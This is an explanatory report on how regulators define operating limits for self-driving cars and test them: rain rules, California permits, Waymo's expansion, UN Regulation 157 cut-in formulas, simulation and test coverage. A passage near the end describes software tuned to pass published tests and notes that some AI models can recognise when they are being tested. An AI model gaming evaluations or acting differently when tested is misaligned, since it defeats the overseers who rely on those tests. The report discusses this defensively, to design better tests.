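| Roads | Type, slope, curves, number and width of lanes, signs, edges, surface, ice, floodwater |
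| Junctions and structures | Roundabouts, crossroads, bridges, tunnels, rail crossings, roadworks, refuse collection |
| Weather | Wind in metres per second, rain in millimetres per hour, snow by how far a person can see |
| Particles in the air | Fog, dust, smoke, sea spray, volcanic ash |
| Light | Day (above 2,000 lux), night (below 1 lux), height and direction of the sun, cloud, street lights |
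| Connectivity | Mobile networks, satellite positioning |
| Traffic | Density, flow, types of road user, animals, emergency vehicles |
| The vehicle itself | Its speed |

Users can add attributes and choose how much detail to give, but a general entry covers every more specific condition under it. A maker that writes only "rain" therefore claims that its car can handle even a cloudburst of more than 100 millimetres an hour.

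ISO distinguishes the conditions a car is designed for (its ODD) from the conditions in the place where it will work (the "target operational domain") and the conditions around it at this moment (the "current operational domain"). For example, a car designed for moderate rain might work in Manchester, where it sometimes rains harder, and be driving in dry weather now. ISO accepts that no practical ODD will cover everything that happens in the target domain, including conditions that nobody thought to list. It therefore calls for an objective boundary and a fallback for when the car crosses it. Neither standard covers the hard parts, which are how to test each attribute and how the car should monitor it.

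### A rule for heavy rain

A maker's evidence might support driving in rain of up to 7.6 millimetres an hour, the point at which Khastgir's "moderate" rain becomes "heavy". That limit is ambiguous without a measurement method, because rain can change within seconds and over tens of metres. Khastgir therefore requires a rain limit to state the period and area over which rain is measured.

The period over which rainfall is averaged can greatly affect the reading. A common kind of rain gauge has a small bucket that tips each time 0.2 millimetres of rain has fallen. In rain of 7.6 millimetres an hour, it tips about every 95 seconds, so a one-minute average would jump between zero and 12 millimetres an hour. The hypothetical rule below instead uses a faster optical sensor on the car, with weather radar as a check.

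| Part of the rule | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Limit | 7.6 mm of rain an hour at the vehicle, averaged over one minute |
| Sensor | Optical rain sensor on the car, checked against weather radar |
| Margin | The car acts when its sensor reads 4.2 mm an hour |
| Car not yet on a trip | Stays parked |
| Car already on the road | Slows down and, within two minutes, stops in a safe place outside the traffic lanes |
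| Sensor fails or disagrees with radar | The car treats the rain as heavy |
| Restart | After ten minutes below 3 mm an hour |

The margin allows for the rain getting heavier before the car stops and for the sensor reading too low. The car needs up to two minutes to find somewhere to stop. If the rain can strengthen by 1 millimetre an hour every minute, the car must act when the true rate is 5.6 millimetres an hour, which is 2 below the limit. If the sensor can also read 25% too low, a true rate of 5.6 may show as 5.6 × 0.75, or 4.2.

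This caution means the company loses some trips. If the sensor reads 25% too high, the car stops at a true rate of 3.4 millimetres an hour, less than half the limit. With a sensor accurate to 10%, the trigger rises to 5.0 millimetres an hour, and the car never stops at a true rate below 4.6. A company that wants to drive in more rain may gain more by buying a more accurate sensor than by arguing for a looser rule.

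A margin of this size is too small for a thunderstorm, in which rain can go from light to violent before the car can pull over. The car will then spend a minute or two driving outside its limit, so the maker also needs evidence that the fallback works in heavier rain than the permit allows. Weather radar helps by letting the operator keep cars away from an approaching storm. Otherwise, every car in the district may try to stop at once and block the road.

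Slowing a vehicle down is often better than stopping it. Khastgir gives the example of a car limited to 70 miles an hour in dry weather and 40 in rain. On the same surface, the car needs about a third of the distance to brake to a stop at 40 as it does at 70. Even if rain halves its grip, it needs only about 65% of the distance it would need at 70 on a dry road. However, slowing down doesn't help the car detect a pedestrian through spray, and it won't brake for a pedestrian it can't detect.

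### How conditions multiply

The rain rule covers rain alone, but a car that can handle rain and can handle darkness may still fail on a wet road at night under oncoming headlights. If driving conditions are described by ten attributes with four values each, there are 4^10, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. Even if every test mile fell in a different combination, 50,000 miles would cover fewer than 5% of them.

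Excluding the worst value of each attribute cuts the million combinations to 3^10, or 59,049, a reduction of 94%. This is the strongest practical argument for a narrow ODD. Many of the million combinations are impossible or very rare, but nobody can safely ignore the rare ones without first identifying them.

A checklist with a yes or no beside each attribute cannot express rules about combinations. It can allow the car to use motorways and to drive in rain, but it cannot forbid driving on motorways in rain. Khastgir therefore also gives a format in sentences, with exceptions such as "In rainfall we do not allow [motorways]", and ISO's format also allows conditional statements. Someone still has to know which exceptions to write, and in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) consider it almost impossible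 to define some connections between conditions beforehand, particularly those involving weather.

A proposed alternative is to derive the operational design domain (ODD) from recorded data. Each recorded condition that belongs in the ODD gets a score of 1, and the score falls off smoothly for conditions that differ from it. A new condition takes a score from each nearby recording, and the method combines these scores as 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…, where a₁ and a₂ are the first two scores. For example, scores of 0.5 and 0.6 give a total of 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The condition counts as inside the ODD if its total exceeds a set threshold. If a condition known to lie outside the ODD scores too high, the method makes the scores from the recordings responsible fall off faster.

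The researchers tried this on artificial data and an aviation problem, not on cars. It would capture combinations that no expert thought of, but someone must still decide which recordings belong inside the limit, and similarity to past driving does not guarantee safety. A police officer could not check such a limit at the roadside.

In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) derived human-readable rules for an automated parking system. They started from the ways the system might hit a pedestrian, traced each to measurable conditions, and refined the limits with decision trees, which learn "if–then" rules from simulated runs. The resulting speed limits depend on the combination of light, visibility and rain.

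Some of the printed rules are odd, though. For one range of lighting, they both permit and forbid driving at 60 kilometres an hour in light rain. In very heavy rain, one rule permits that speed when visibility is below about 2.6 kilometres, and another forbids it when visibility is better. These are probably quirks of the simulated data or of how the rules were written out. An engineer could catch them because the rules are readable, and they are a good reason to read learned limits before putting them into a permit.

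### The case against ordinary performance standards

London and Danks (2018), in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*, doubt that regulators can adapt ordinary vehicle standards to self-driving cars. They argue that a performance standard states how well a part must work in a known context and relies on something else to ensure that the part is used in that context. The other components do this for an engine module, and the driver does it for cruise control by judging from the road whether a steady speed is sensible.

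A self-driving car takes over the driver's job of judging what sort of situation it is in and choosing how to behave. Engineers build these cars to handle situations that nobody can specify in advance, so regulators cannot specify what a standard would need to cover. A human driving test doesn't solve this problem, because its short course assumes a human learner.

According to London and Danks, a regulator would first have to know whether the contexts form a closed set and whether each has features that reliably identify it. The regulator would also have to know whether those features still work when traffic changes or the car moves to another city, and whether the sensors can detect them in all conditions. Other questions are how well the car behaves once it has identified the context, and how quickly it recovers from getting it wrong. Ordinary standards depend on favourable answers to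 all of these questions, London and Danks argue, though they don't think the questions are unanswerable.

The argument goes a little too far. A crash-rate target is also a performance standard, and it needs no list of contexts, because the car meets them as it drives in the city. London and Danks reply, in effect, that a regulator can learn little from a claim such as two million miles without an accident unless it comes with details of where and how the car drove them. That was fair in 2018. Regulators can learn a good deal about how safely Waymo drives in its current cities by comparing its record over 271 million miles with that of human drivers in the same places. The argument still holds for the next city, because that record is much weaker evidence of how safely the cars would drive there.

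### Approval in stages, as for drugs

London and Danks propose regulating self-driving cars like new drugs, which also work in surroundings that nobody fully understands. The regulator would approve an "ensemble" of the hardware, the software, and the assumptions about where the vehicle will drive and what it will encounter.

One example is a delivery truck that runs between an airport and a few depots on controlled roads. If the same truck, with the same software, is sent to any address in a city, the ensemble of truck, software and routes is different and needs a new evaluation. Even the depot truck will eventually encounter a closed road, so it must either be able to handle other routes or operate under a tighter limit.

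Approval would come in stages:

- In early-phase testing, developers use simulation and closed sites to find where the system begins to fail, and from that they set provisional limits.
- In transitional testing, the vehicle goes onto real roads under close monitoring, beginning in ideal conditions and moving to harder ones. Developers choose the situations deliberately instead of simply accumulating miles.
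- In confirmatory testing, trained engineers supervise the vehicle at first and log every intervention. The purpose is to measure how reliable it is in uncontrolled conditions over an adequate period.

Approval would cover only the contexts in which the vehicle had met its benchmarks, and monitoring would continue afterwards, as it does for medicines. A new agency, modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, could keep a vehicle off the market, order changes and demand all the data, while keeping trade secrets confidential. Over time, the agency could build its own simulations and tests.

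Proponents of strict approval raise several objections to it themselves, including that more testing and disclosure would slow development. They reply that society accepts this delay for drugs, because failures injure people and buyers cannot judge the product themselves. Strict approval could even help careful makers, since a cheap and dangerous rival might turn the public against all self-driving vehicles.

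Another objection is that the later stages are experiments on the public. Unlike a patient in a drug trial, a cyclist beside a test car has not given informed consent. London and Danks accept that this is a legitimate ethical concern, but they think some learning has to happen on real roads, and that an agency able to stop the experiment protects people better than the existing system did. This is a reason to have the agency, which could act on the cyclist's behalf, but the cyclist still has not consented.

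They also expect political resistance, because the benefits would be spread over many people while a few developers bore the costs. They mention regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees, but offer no remedy. The danger is real here, since the agency will have to hire many of its experts on these systems from a handful of companies.

One weakness of the comparison with medicine is that it doesn't address who controls the product's use. Doctors decide which patients get a drug and don't usually work for its maker, whereas Waymo both develops the driving system and decides each day where to send it.

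### California's stages

California already has something like this sequence. A manufacturer tests with a safety driver, then without one, before applying for deployment. Under the April 2026 rules, a light vehicle must complete 50,000 miles in each test phase and a heavy one must complete 500,000, according to the California DMV. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* sets the requirement at 10,000 miles for low-speed vehicles.

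Light vehicles must cover their test miles "throughout the intended operational design domain", but the order sets no minimum for any particular condition. For heavy trucks, it also requires testing in all the conditions in which the system is meant to operate. A car company could therefore drive most of its test miles in sunshine, mileage that London and Danks consider uninformative. The department need not accept such a record, because it reviews the safety case and can ask for more information.

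A manufacturer that already has a permit must apply to amend it before it:

- changes the level of automation or adds a vehicle model;
- adds a type of road or a new area;
- raises the top speed by more than 15 miles an hour;
- changes the days or hours of operation;
- removes a restricted condition, such as a ban on driving in snow.

An amendment for a light vehicle requires 25,000 test miles and an updated safety case. Halving the mileage doubles the upper limit that testing can establish for the crash rate, to about 30 times the human rate, so most of the confidence in the car's safety has to come from its record elsewhere and from the safety case.

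The list does not include new versions of the software. London and Danks would require a fresh evaluation whenever any part of the ensemble changed, including the code. California applies that idea to the map and the vehicle but not to the driving software. Full re-approval of every update would probably be unworkable and would delay safety fixes, but the omission leaves a large gap. The speed clause is also loose. Read on its own, it would let a car approved for 45 miles an hour go up to 60 without an amendment, even though the car needs 78% more distance to stop at that speed.

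### How Waymo's permitted area grew

Waymo has gone through all these stages, mostly under California's earlier rules. The California DMV has allowed it to test with a safety driver since 2014. The table shows what followed. From 2024, each date in the middle column is the DMV's approval of the area, followed by the Public Utilities Commission's approval of the passenger safety plan for it.

| Stage | Approval | Area |
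|---|---|---|
| Driverless testing | October 2018 | Mountain View, Palo Alto and three neighbouring towns |
| Paid driverless rides | August 2023, on an application of December 2022 | San Francisco and part of San Mateo County |
| Expansion | January 2024; March 2024 | Parts of the Los Angeles area and more of the San Francisco Peninsula |
| Expansion | March 2025; May 2025 | More of the Peninsula, including San José |
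| Expansion | November 2025; August 2026 | Further parts of Northern and Southern California |

The last expansion is by far the largest. Particle.news' *California DMV Widens Waymo Robotaxi Zone to Entire Bay Area* describes it as running from the Bay Area through Sacramento, and in the south from Santa Clarita to the Mexican border. The August 2026 decision opened the new area to paying passengers without enlarging it further.

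The other limits loosened as the map grew. In 2018, Waymo wrote that its cars could handle fog and light rain, and its permit allowed speeds of up to 65 miles an hour, as Gizmodo reported. The first paid service had the same top speed and could run at any hour in rain and fog, according to the CPUC's *Draft Resolution TL-19144*. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) now covers every type of road, every speed limit, all hours and all rain and fog. It excludes driverless operation only when there is "widespread snow or ice accumulation on the roadway". (The statement dates from before the November 2026 restriction on freeway driving.)

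Other companies have had much tighter limits. According to a list the California DMV published in 2025, WeRide could test in San Jose and Santa Clara by day, at up to 50 miles an hour and in nothing worse than light rain or similar weather. Zoox could drive on a few streets in San Francisco at up to 45 miles an hour and in Foster City at up to 40. Waymo's permit covers almost anywhere in a large part of California, in almost any weather the area gets, so the regulator has to judge whether the car is safe in a much wider range of conditions.

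### Who draws the limit

The manufacturer proposes the ODD and the DMV accepts or refuses it. In practice, much of the restriction comes from narrower limits that the manufacturer sets itself. Waymo reserves the right to change the operating parameters of some or all of its cars at any time, for example in certain weather or around certain road features. It also says it validates the system in each new area before starting driverless service there. So its cars may well stay off a road in a storm even when the permit would allow them on it.

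This arrangement has advantages because Waymo knows its cars better than the DMV does and can react to a storm within minutes, while amending a permit takes months. But a company can relax its own limits as quickly as it tightens them, and the published statement gives no figures for them. The snow exclusion, for example, sets no threshold for "widespread" snow, so two people could disagree about whether it applies to a half-covered street.

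The DMV itself bars driverless heavy trucks from local roads with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour or less, except on a direct route to places such as depots and fuel stations. It can also narrow an existing ODD by area, road type, weather or hours when it finds a problem.

Emergency officials can also set temporary limits. When they send a message, a company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area. A car travelling at 25 miles an hour covers about 0.8 miles in that time, so it could reach a nearby fire before receiving the instruction.

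Cities receive notice of the ODD and the start date but have no veto. In a protest to the California Public Utilities Commission, San Diego's transit agency argued that local governments should have a say in whether Waymo's service comes to them. Waymo answered that the commission had already declined to let cities block the service because that would produce a patchwork of local rules. Commission staff agreed that the transit agency was reopening a settled question and referred it to the commission's wider rulemaking.

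A patchwork of local rules would complicate trips that cross several city boundaries. But a transit agency knows which trolley crossings cause trouble, and a formal right to propose conditions would let regulators use that knowledge without giving anyone a veto. Khastgir imagines councils going further and writing an operational design domain into their contracts for automated services.

### Whether the car can tell that it has left

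The California DMV requires manufacturers to certify that a vehicle cannot drive itself outside its operational design domain (ODD). Manufacturers can reasonably promise this for location and time, because a car can check both with a map, satellite positioning and a clock. The promise is much harder to keep for weather and road surface, which the car must first recognise.

Instruments don't fully solve this. Visibility, the usual measure of fog, describes what human eyes can see, and Khastgir cautions that it applies directly only to sensors that use visible light. Fog that obscures a camera's view may affect radar much less. A rule based on visibility could therefore stop a car that can still sense the road, or permit one whose laser scanner is working poorly.

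The greater danger is that one fault makes both the car and its safeguard fail. Suppose that in thick fog the car's monitor fails to notice the fog 5% of the time, and its detector misses a pedestrian 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, both happen in 0.5% of encounters. If they share a cause, such as a dirty camera, the figure can be as high as 5%. Weather reports from outside the car are valuable because they don't depend on its sensors, though they are less precise about the street it is on.

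Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance propose that the car estimate its own reliability as it drives. Their method feeds measurements of the surroundings into a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities, to calculate how likely the object detector is to work. In an invented example, the detector is right 99% of the time in clear air and 90% in thick fog, and the car estimates a 30% chance of thick fog. Its expected reliability is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.90, or 96.3%. If a rule required at least 97%, the car would have to stop, even though it isn't certain about the fog. The figures for each condition must come from testing, however, and the calculation will be wrong if the car assigns a high probability to the wrong weather.

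A second neural network could watch for unfamiliar conditions, but a regulator would have to assess that network too. Christensen and colleagues excluded such detectors from their comparison for this reason, noting that a learned detector would need its own ODD. A simple rain sensor indicates danger less precisely, but an inspector can test it by spraying it with water.

### Driver assistance

None of these limits applies if the maker sells the product as driver assistance. Tesla has sold its Full Self-Driving software as an aid to a driver who must keep watching the road. California requires no deployment permit, test mileage or approved ODD for such a product, even if it steers, brakes and changes lanes by itself for the whole trip. The ODD standards are also written mainly for Levels 3 and 4. Khastgir advises that drivers should not be able to switch on a Level 1 or 2 feature outside its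 ODD, but the document does not require this.

The exemption follows from the reasoning about cruise control. If a person judges the road and stays ready to take over, that person identifies the context and the software doesn't have to. But the better the software drives, the less the driver has to do, and the easier it is to stop paying attention. Nobody tests whether the buyer can supervise a machine for hours, whereas the safety driver in a test car is trained to do so. A maker can therefore reach the public sooner, and on more roads, by leaving the responsibility with the customer than by taking it on.

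California now relies somewhat less on a company's label when it decides whether a vehicle counts as autonomous. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that, under the new rules, the department can consider demonstrations by the manufacturer, reports from other agencies and media coverage. That should help against a company that calls its product driver assistance but presents it as a car that drives itself. It doesn't help when a product does require supervision and its owners don't provide it. For those products, a regulator could make Khastgir's advice compulsory, so that the feature would not switch on outside the roads and conditions for which the maker had evidence.

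## Testing how the vehicle behaves in chosen situations

Scenario tests check how a car behaves in situations chosen in advance, within the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it may drive. A fleet may drive for years before another car cuts in dangerously close on a wet night, but an engineer can stage that event in a simulator within seconds.

### From a list of abilities to a test case

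Engineers start by listing what the vehicle must be able to do. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) lists 21 abilities: eight for motorways, such as merging; eight for cities, such as turning left across oncoming traffic; and five for freight depots. The three researchers, who work at the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, call the list illustrative. An ability becomes testable once it has conditions and a pass mark. For example, engineers can test "change lanes" once it becomes "change lanes in rain at 105 kilometres an hour with a two-second gap".

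The next step is to combine the abilities with the operating conditions. Shinde and colleagues sort conditions into six layers: road shape, signs and rules, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, weather and light, and digital information. With only five values per layer, there are 5^6, or 15,625, combinations of conditions, and including 21 abilities brings the total to 328,125. Many of these make no sense, such as a truck docking on a motorway, but there are still far too many to test on a track.

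Engineers then choose exact values. In one of the Torc examples, a self-driving car changes lanes at night in the rain on a three-lane motorway while another car moves into the same lane, 1.5 seconds from a collision. To pass the test, the self-driving car must keep a minimum time gap, increased by 20% for the rain and darkness. It must also limit its sideways acceleration and settle in the middle of the new lane within three seconds.

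The European Union's 2022 regulation on driverless vehicles requires manufacturers to cover normal driving, critical situations and failures. They can find scenarios in recorded traffic or through expert analysis of hazards. For critical scenarios, the values shouldn't be limited to the extremes already recorded. This is sensible because a database of ordinary driving contains few extremes.

Most cases run only in simulation. A smaller number run on a test track, where real sensors and brakes must respond to dummies and robot-driven targets, and a few run on public roads. Inspectors also feed false signals into individual components to see how the car responds to a fault.

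To pass the European tests, a car travelling at up to 60 kilometres an hour must not hit a pedestrian who walks across its path in plain view. If something hides the pedestrian, the car must slow by at least 20 kilometres an hour before impact. A car doing 30 miles an hour (48 kilometres an hour) could therefore slow to 28 kilometres an hour, hit a child who steps out from behind a parked van, and still pass. At that speed, the car would have about a third of its original kinetic energy.

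### One cut-in, worked through

UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping covers cars that drive themselves on motorways at up to 130 kilometres an hour. The UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) publishes the regulation, which includes a formula for cut-ins, where another vehicle moves into the lane ahead of the car.

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 25 metres per second (90 kilometres an hour) when a car in the next lane, travelling at 15 metres per second, moves in front of it. The slower car drifts sideways at 1 metre per second and is 12 metres ahead when its front wheel is 30 centimetres over the line. The gap is closing at 10 metres per second, so if nobody reacted, the cars would touch 1.2 seconds later. This interval is called the time to collision.

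Under Regulation 157, the self-driving car must avoid a crash if the time to collision at the moment of the cut-in is more than v ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds, where v is the closing speed and 6 is the assumed braking in metres per second squared. The extra 0.35 seconds gives the car time to react and build up braking force. In this cut-in the closing speed is 10 metres per second, so the threshold is 10 ÷ 12 + 0.35, or 1.18 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of 11.8 metres. The actual gap of 12 metres is about 20 centimetres over the threshold, so the car has to avoid the crash. The rule applies only if the other car holds its speed and its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

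In situations the specific rules don't cover, the car must do at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". The regulation offers two computer models of such a driver as guidance, and both can only brake, not steer.

The threshold model reacts once the other car's centre is more than 37.5 centimetres from the middle of its lane. It allows 0.4 seconds to judge the risk, 0.75 seconds to start braking, and another 0.6 seconds to reach full braking of 7.6 metres per second squared. It brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away.

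The anticipating model reacts as soon as the other car's sideways speed would bring the two cars together. It begins to brake 0.75 seconds later, in proportion to the danger, at up to 4 metres per second squared for a mild threat and 6 for a serious one.

The table applies both models to the 12-metre cut-in, with lanes 3.5 metres wide and cars 1.9 metres wide and 4.5 metres long. It gives times relative to the moment the wheel is 30 centimetres over the line.

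| | Threshold model | Anticipating model |
|---|---|---|
| Notices the cut-in | 0.73 s before | 1.10 s before |
| Starts to brake | 0.43 s after | 0.35 s before |
| Gap at that point | 7.8 m | 15.5 m |
| Gap it needs | 9.5 m | 14.1 m at most |
| Result | Hits the other car at 5 m/s (18 km/h) | Avoids it by at least 1.4 m |

Only one of the two careful-driver models crashes here, so whether the crash is labelled "preventable" depends on which model the assessor uses. The formula gives the same result as the anticipating model in this case. UNECE expects automated systems to avoid some crashes that a human could not.

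The gap that the threshold model needs to avoid a crash also depends on the other car's sideways speed. It is 13.7 metres at 1 metre per second, but only 6.5 metres at half that speed, because the slower drift gives more warning. The formula requires a self-driving car to avoid the crash only if the gap is at least 11.8 metres, whichever of these speeds applies. A self-driving car that hit a slowly drifting car from 8 metres would satisfy the formula, even though the threshold model would have avoided the crash. The careful-driver clause should cover this case, but the models are only guidance.

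The European Union's rules for driverless vehicles use the same kind of formula with 0.25 seconds instead of 0.35, which reduces the gap to 10.8 metres. For a shuttle with standing passengers, the rules assume braking of only 2.4 metres per second squared, because hard braking could throw people to the floor. The shuttle has to avoid this collision only if the gap is more than 22.4 metres, so the rule protects its passengers partly by accepting more risk to people in other cars.

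### Whether the model drivers are careful

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both models on 38 real near-crashes in which another car cut in. They took the cases from a large American study that had put cameras and radar in volunteers' cars. For each one, they reconstructed the other car's path, removed the human driver's braking and let each model drive instead.

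The threshold model generally braked later than the human drivers had, and crashed in three of the 38 events. The anticipating model braked much earlier than the drivers, perhaps because it is too sensitive to small sideways movements. In the worked example, it would react to a car 23 metres ahead that drifted towards it at about half a metre per second. Olleja and colleagues concluded that the threshold model is less competent than a careful driver, that the anticipating model is too careful, and that both need substantial improvement before regulators rely on them.

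The test was slightly unfair to the models. Every event was a near-crash in which the driver had avoided a collision by braking, so the models could at best match the drivers' record of no crashes. The sample also left out drivers who swerved or whom the study had marked as distracted. But three crashes are still hard to justify in a model of a careful driver, and the comparison of braking times doesn't depend on who avoided a crash.

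These models define "careful" precisely enough for an engineer to dispute the definition, unlike a phrase in a statute. But a pass mark with two decimal places can look better founded than it is. UNECE gives no source for the threshold model's values, although Japan's car industry has published some of the background.

### Who runs the tests

In European approval, the manufacturer runs most of the tests, according to *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025), non-binding guidance from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The approval authority agrees the test values with the manufacturer and checks that they cover a wide enough range. It then chooses which tests to conduct or watch. It must do some physical testing, but it decides how much, and simulation alone is never enough for approval.

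The value of these checks depends on how many the authority runs. Suppose 5% of a manufacturer's reported passes would fail if an inspector repeated them. If the authority repeats 20 tests at random, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one failure. It needs to repeat 45 for a 90% chance. An authority with few staff might reasonably stop before 45, and the guidance sets no minimum.

Under the guidance, a manufacturer that adds a location to the ODD must also amend the approval and may have to run further tests. It has to show that the car obeys traffic law in every member state where it will drive, but the authority need not test the car in each of them. This avoids much duplicated work, but it can leave French authorities, for example, relying on a German inspector's assessment of how the car drives in Paris.

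### Whether to trust the simulator

Since most of the evidence comes from simulation, regulators need to know whether a vehicle that passes a simulated test would behave the same way in reality. The European Union requires manufacturers to define what their simulator is for, show that it is valid for each kind of scenario, and compare its results with physical tests. Ciuffo and colleagues consider it crucial that the authority approves these tools before the manufacturer uses them for approval tests.

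The basic check is to run the same cases on the track and in the simulator. An authority might compare how much room the car has left in 20 cut-ins. Suppose the simulator overstates this room by 0.5 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. The authority could then accept a simulated pass only if the car has at least 0.5 + 2 × 0.3, or 1.1 metres, to spare. The 12-metre cut-in, with its 20-centimetre margin, would have to be tested on the track.

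Braking is fairly easy to simulate because the physics is well known. Reproducing what the car perceives is much harder. A simulator could get the stopping distance right to the centimetre and still draw rain that obscures the cameras' view less than real rain does. Comparisons between simulator and track results should therefore include what the car detected and when, as well as where it stopped. They should also include cases that the car fails on the track, because a simulator that cannot reproduce known failures is unlikely to reveal new ones.

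The authority should pick its 20 cases after the manufacturer has finished adjusting the simulator. Otherwise the manufacturer can tune the simulator to match them and learn little about other cases. Guidance for the UN's new regulations on automated driving also covers simulator credibility, but it was still a draft in May 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

### Concentrating on dangerous cases

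Simulating ordinary traffic is an inefficient way to test safety because nearly all driving is uneventful. The European Union suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative safety target. A manufacturer would need 30 million simulated hours without a death, or about 3,400 years of driving, to demonstrate that rate by the 3/n rule.

Importance sampling shortens testing by making dangerous events more common, then correcting the results for their real frequency. Suppose one encounter in 10,000 is a very close cut-in, and the car crashes in one in 100 of those. That is one crash per million encounters, so an engineer would need about 100 million ordinary encounters to see 100 crashes.

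If the simulator instead makes half of all encounters close cut-ins, the car crashes once in 200 encounters, or 100 times in 20,000. Close cut-ins are 5,000 times as common as in real traffic, so each crash counts as 1/5,000 of a crash. The estimated crash rate is 100 ÷ 5,000 ÷ 20,000, which is again one per million. This method needs 5,000 times fewer simulated encounters.

The method depends on knowing which events are dangerous. Suppose the car also crashes once in an encounter that was assumed to be safe, for example because it mistakes a shadow for a wall. The test includes such encounters only half as often as they occur in real traffic, so this crash counts double, and the estimate jumps from one per million to about 101 per million. A manufacturer would be wrong to dismiss the crash as a fluke, because it may point to a much larger risk than all the expected crashes together.

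The best-known demonstration is *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, which Feng and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2023. They trained simulated drivers to make dangerous moves when those moves mattered most. The simulated drivers could learn nothing from most moments in traffic, so the researchers removed the uneventful ones from the training data. A real automated car then drove on test tracks while its software received data from both its real surroundings and virtual traffic. The method reduced the driving needed to estimate the crash rate by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. If the same reduction applied to estimating the death rate, 30 million hours of driving would fall to between 300 and 30,000.

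The University of Michigan's Mcity test centre has proposed a two-part assessment, with a "driver licensing test" of set situations and a "driving intelligence test" in simulated traffic. Any estimate of crash rates from simulated traffic relies on a model of how often real drivers do dangerous things. If real drivers cut in closely twice as often as the model assumes, the true rate of crashes from close cut-ins is twice the estimate.

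### Measuring what the tests cover

A manufacturer can run a million tests that are nearly all alike, so regulators need some measure of how much of the operational design domain (ODD) the tests cover. The available measures use conflicting criteria for a good set of tests.

A regulator could make a table of the 21 abilities against the six layers of conditions and look for empty boxes. This is easy to check and exposes obvious omissions, such as a car that has never made an unprotected left turn in the dark. But the table doesn't show whether a filled box contains one easy test or a thousand hard ones. Shinde and colleagues knew of no published measure of how fully a set of tests covers such a list, and they leave their own proposed score for future work.

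Another approach is to test every pair of conditions. Ten attributes with four possible values each produce about a million combinations but only 720 different pairs of values, and a few dozen well-chosen tests can include every pair. These tests find faults that depend on two conditions together, such as rain and darkness. They can miss a fault that also requires oncoming headlights, because 30 tests can include fewer than half of the 7,680 possible triples.

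In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) objects that such methods ignore how often each combination occurs. His example is a system that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Neither tester made a mistake, but the true figure for a customer in Germany, where there are about four cats for every three dogs, is 90.7%.

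Wiesbrock therefore adds probabilities to the description of the ODD. An engineer enters how common each condition is (how often it rains, for instance) and how conditions depend on each other, such as temperature on season. An algorithm calculates a full set of probabilities consistent with those entries. Testers can then draw representative cases, calculate how many they need for a given level of confidence, and reweight results from earlier tests. Wiesbrock demonstrates the modelling on automatic trains, which don't face city traffic.

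A representative set of tests is a poor way to find rare faults. Among 10,000 representative tests, a condition that occurs once in 10,000 encounters will appear about once. Importance sampling tests rare conditions more often than they occur and gives each of those results less weight, which keeps the overall estimate representative.

| Measure | What it is good for | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
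| Abilities crossed with conditions | Finding gaps in the test plan | Hard cases within a box |
| Pairs of conditions | Finding simple interactions cheaply | Faults that need three conditions |
| Probabilistic ODD | Estimating how often the car will fail in use | Rare faults, unless testers oversample them |
| Share of a neural network's units that the tests activate | Hints of systematic errors | Whether the car drives safely |

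Regulators would probably do best to use the list of abilities to find gaps and a probabilistic model to interpret the results. In April 2026, however, the European Commission proposed that manufacturers explain the choice and number of scenarios they use to test the fallback response. The proposal dropped references to statistical methods for setting the sample size, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). This gives manufacturers useful flexibility, but makes it harder for an inspector to tell a manufacturer that it has tested too little.

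### How a car can pass and still be unsafe

Anyone can read the cut-in formula in Regulation 157, including the engineers whose cars must pass it. They can train the software on thousands of cut-ins near the threshold until it handles them perfectly, without improving how it deals with anything else. (Some general-purpose AI models can even recognise that they are being tested.)

The authority can catch cars tuned to published tests by choosing its own test values after the manufacturer has frozen the software. Under European law, the authority already defines combinations of speed, position and road curvature. If a tuned car passes every published case but only 90% of unseen ones, it has about a 0.5% chance of passing 50 unseen tests in a row. However, manufacturers then can't know exactly what they must pass, and cars that face different tests are hard to compare. The authority also needs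 a steady supply of new cases, because a manufacturer can train on each one after seeing it.

Given the sensitivity to small input changes that Nolte and colleagues describe, a car that brakes correctly at gaps of 12 and 14 metres may fail to do so at 13. Suppose a scenario has six adjustable values, and the car fails only when all six fall within bands that each cover 5% of their range. The failing region is then 0.05^6 of the whole, or about one part in 64 million, and a million random tests have only a 1.6% chance of hitting it.

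Search software can do better by testing variations of the cases in which the car had the smallest safety margin. This works if small changes to the situation shrink the margin gradually until the car fails, as usually happens when the car brakes too late. It doesn't help much if the car fails to see a pedestrian only in one particular pattern of light. The search also takes a lot of computing, and an authority that wants to run its own needs access to the manufacturer's simulator and software.

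Scripted road users can make a test too harsh or too lenient. In the experiment by Olleja and colleagues, the other car always finished its original manoeuvre, whatever the model driver did. That can be too harsh, because a real driver might have noticed the danger and swerved back. If a self-driving car brakes hard for no reason, a test with no vehicle scripted behind it is too lenient because it records no harm. European tests must confirm that a car merges cooperatively in dense traffic, but a scripted test can hardly show this, since cooperation requires both sides to respond.

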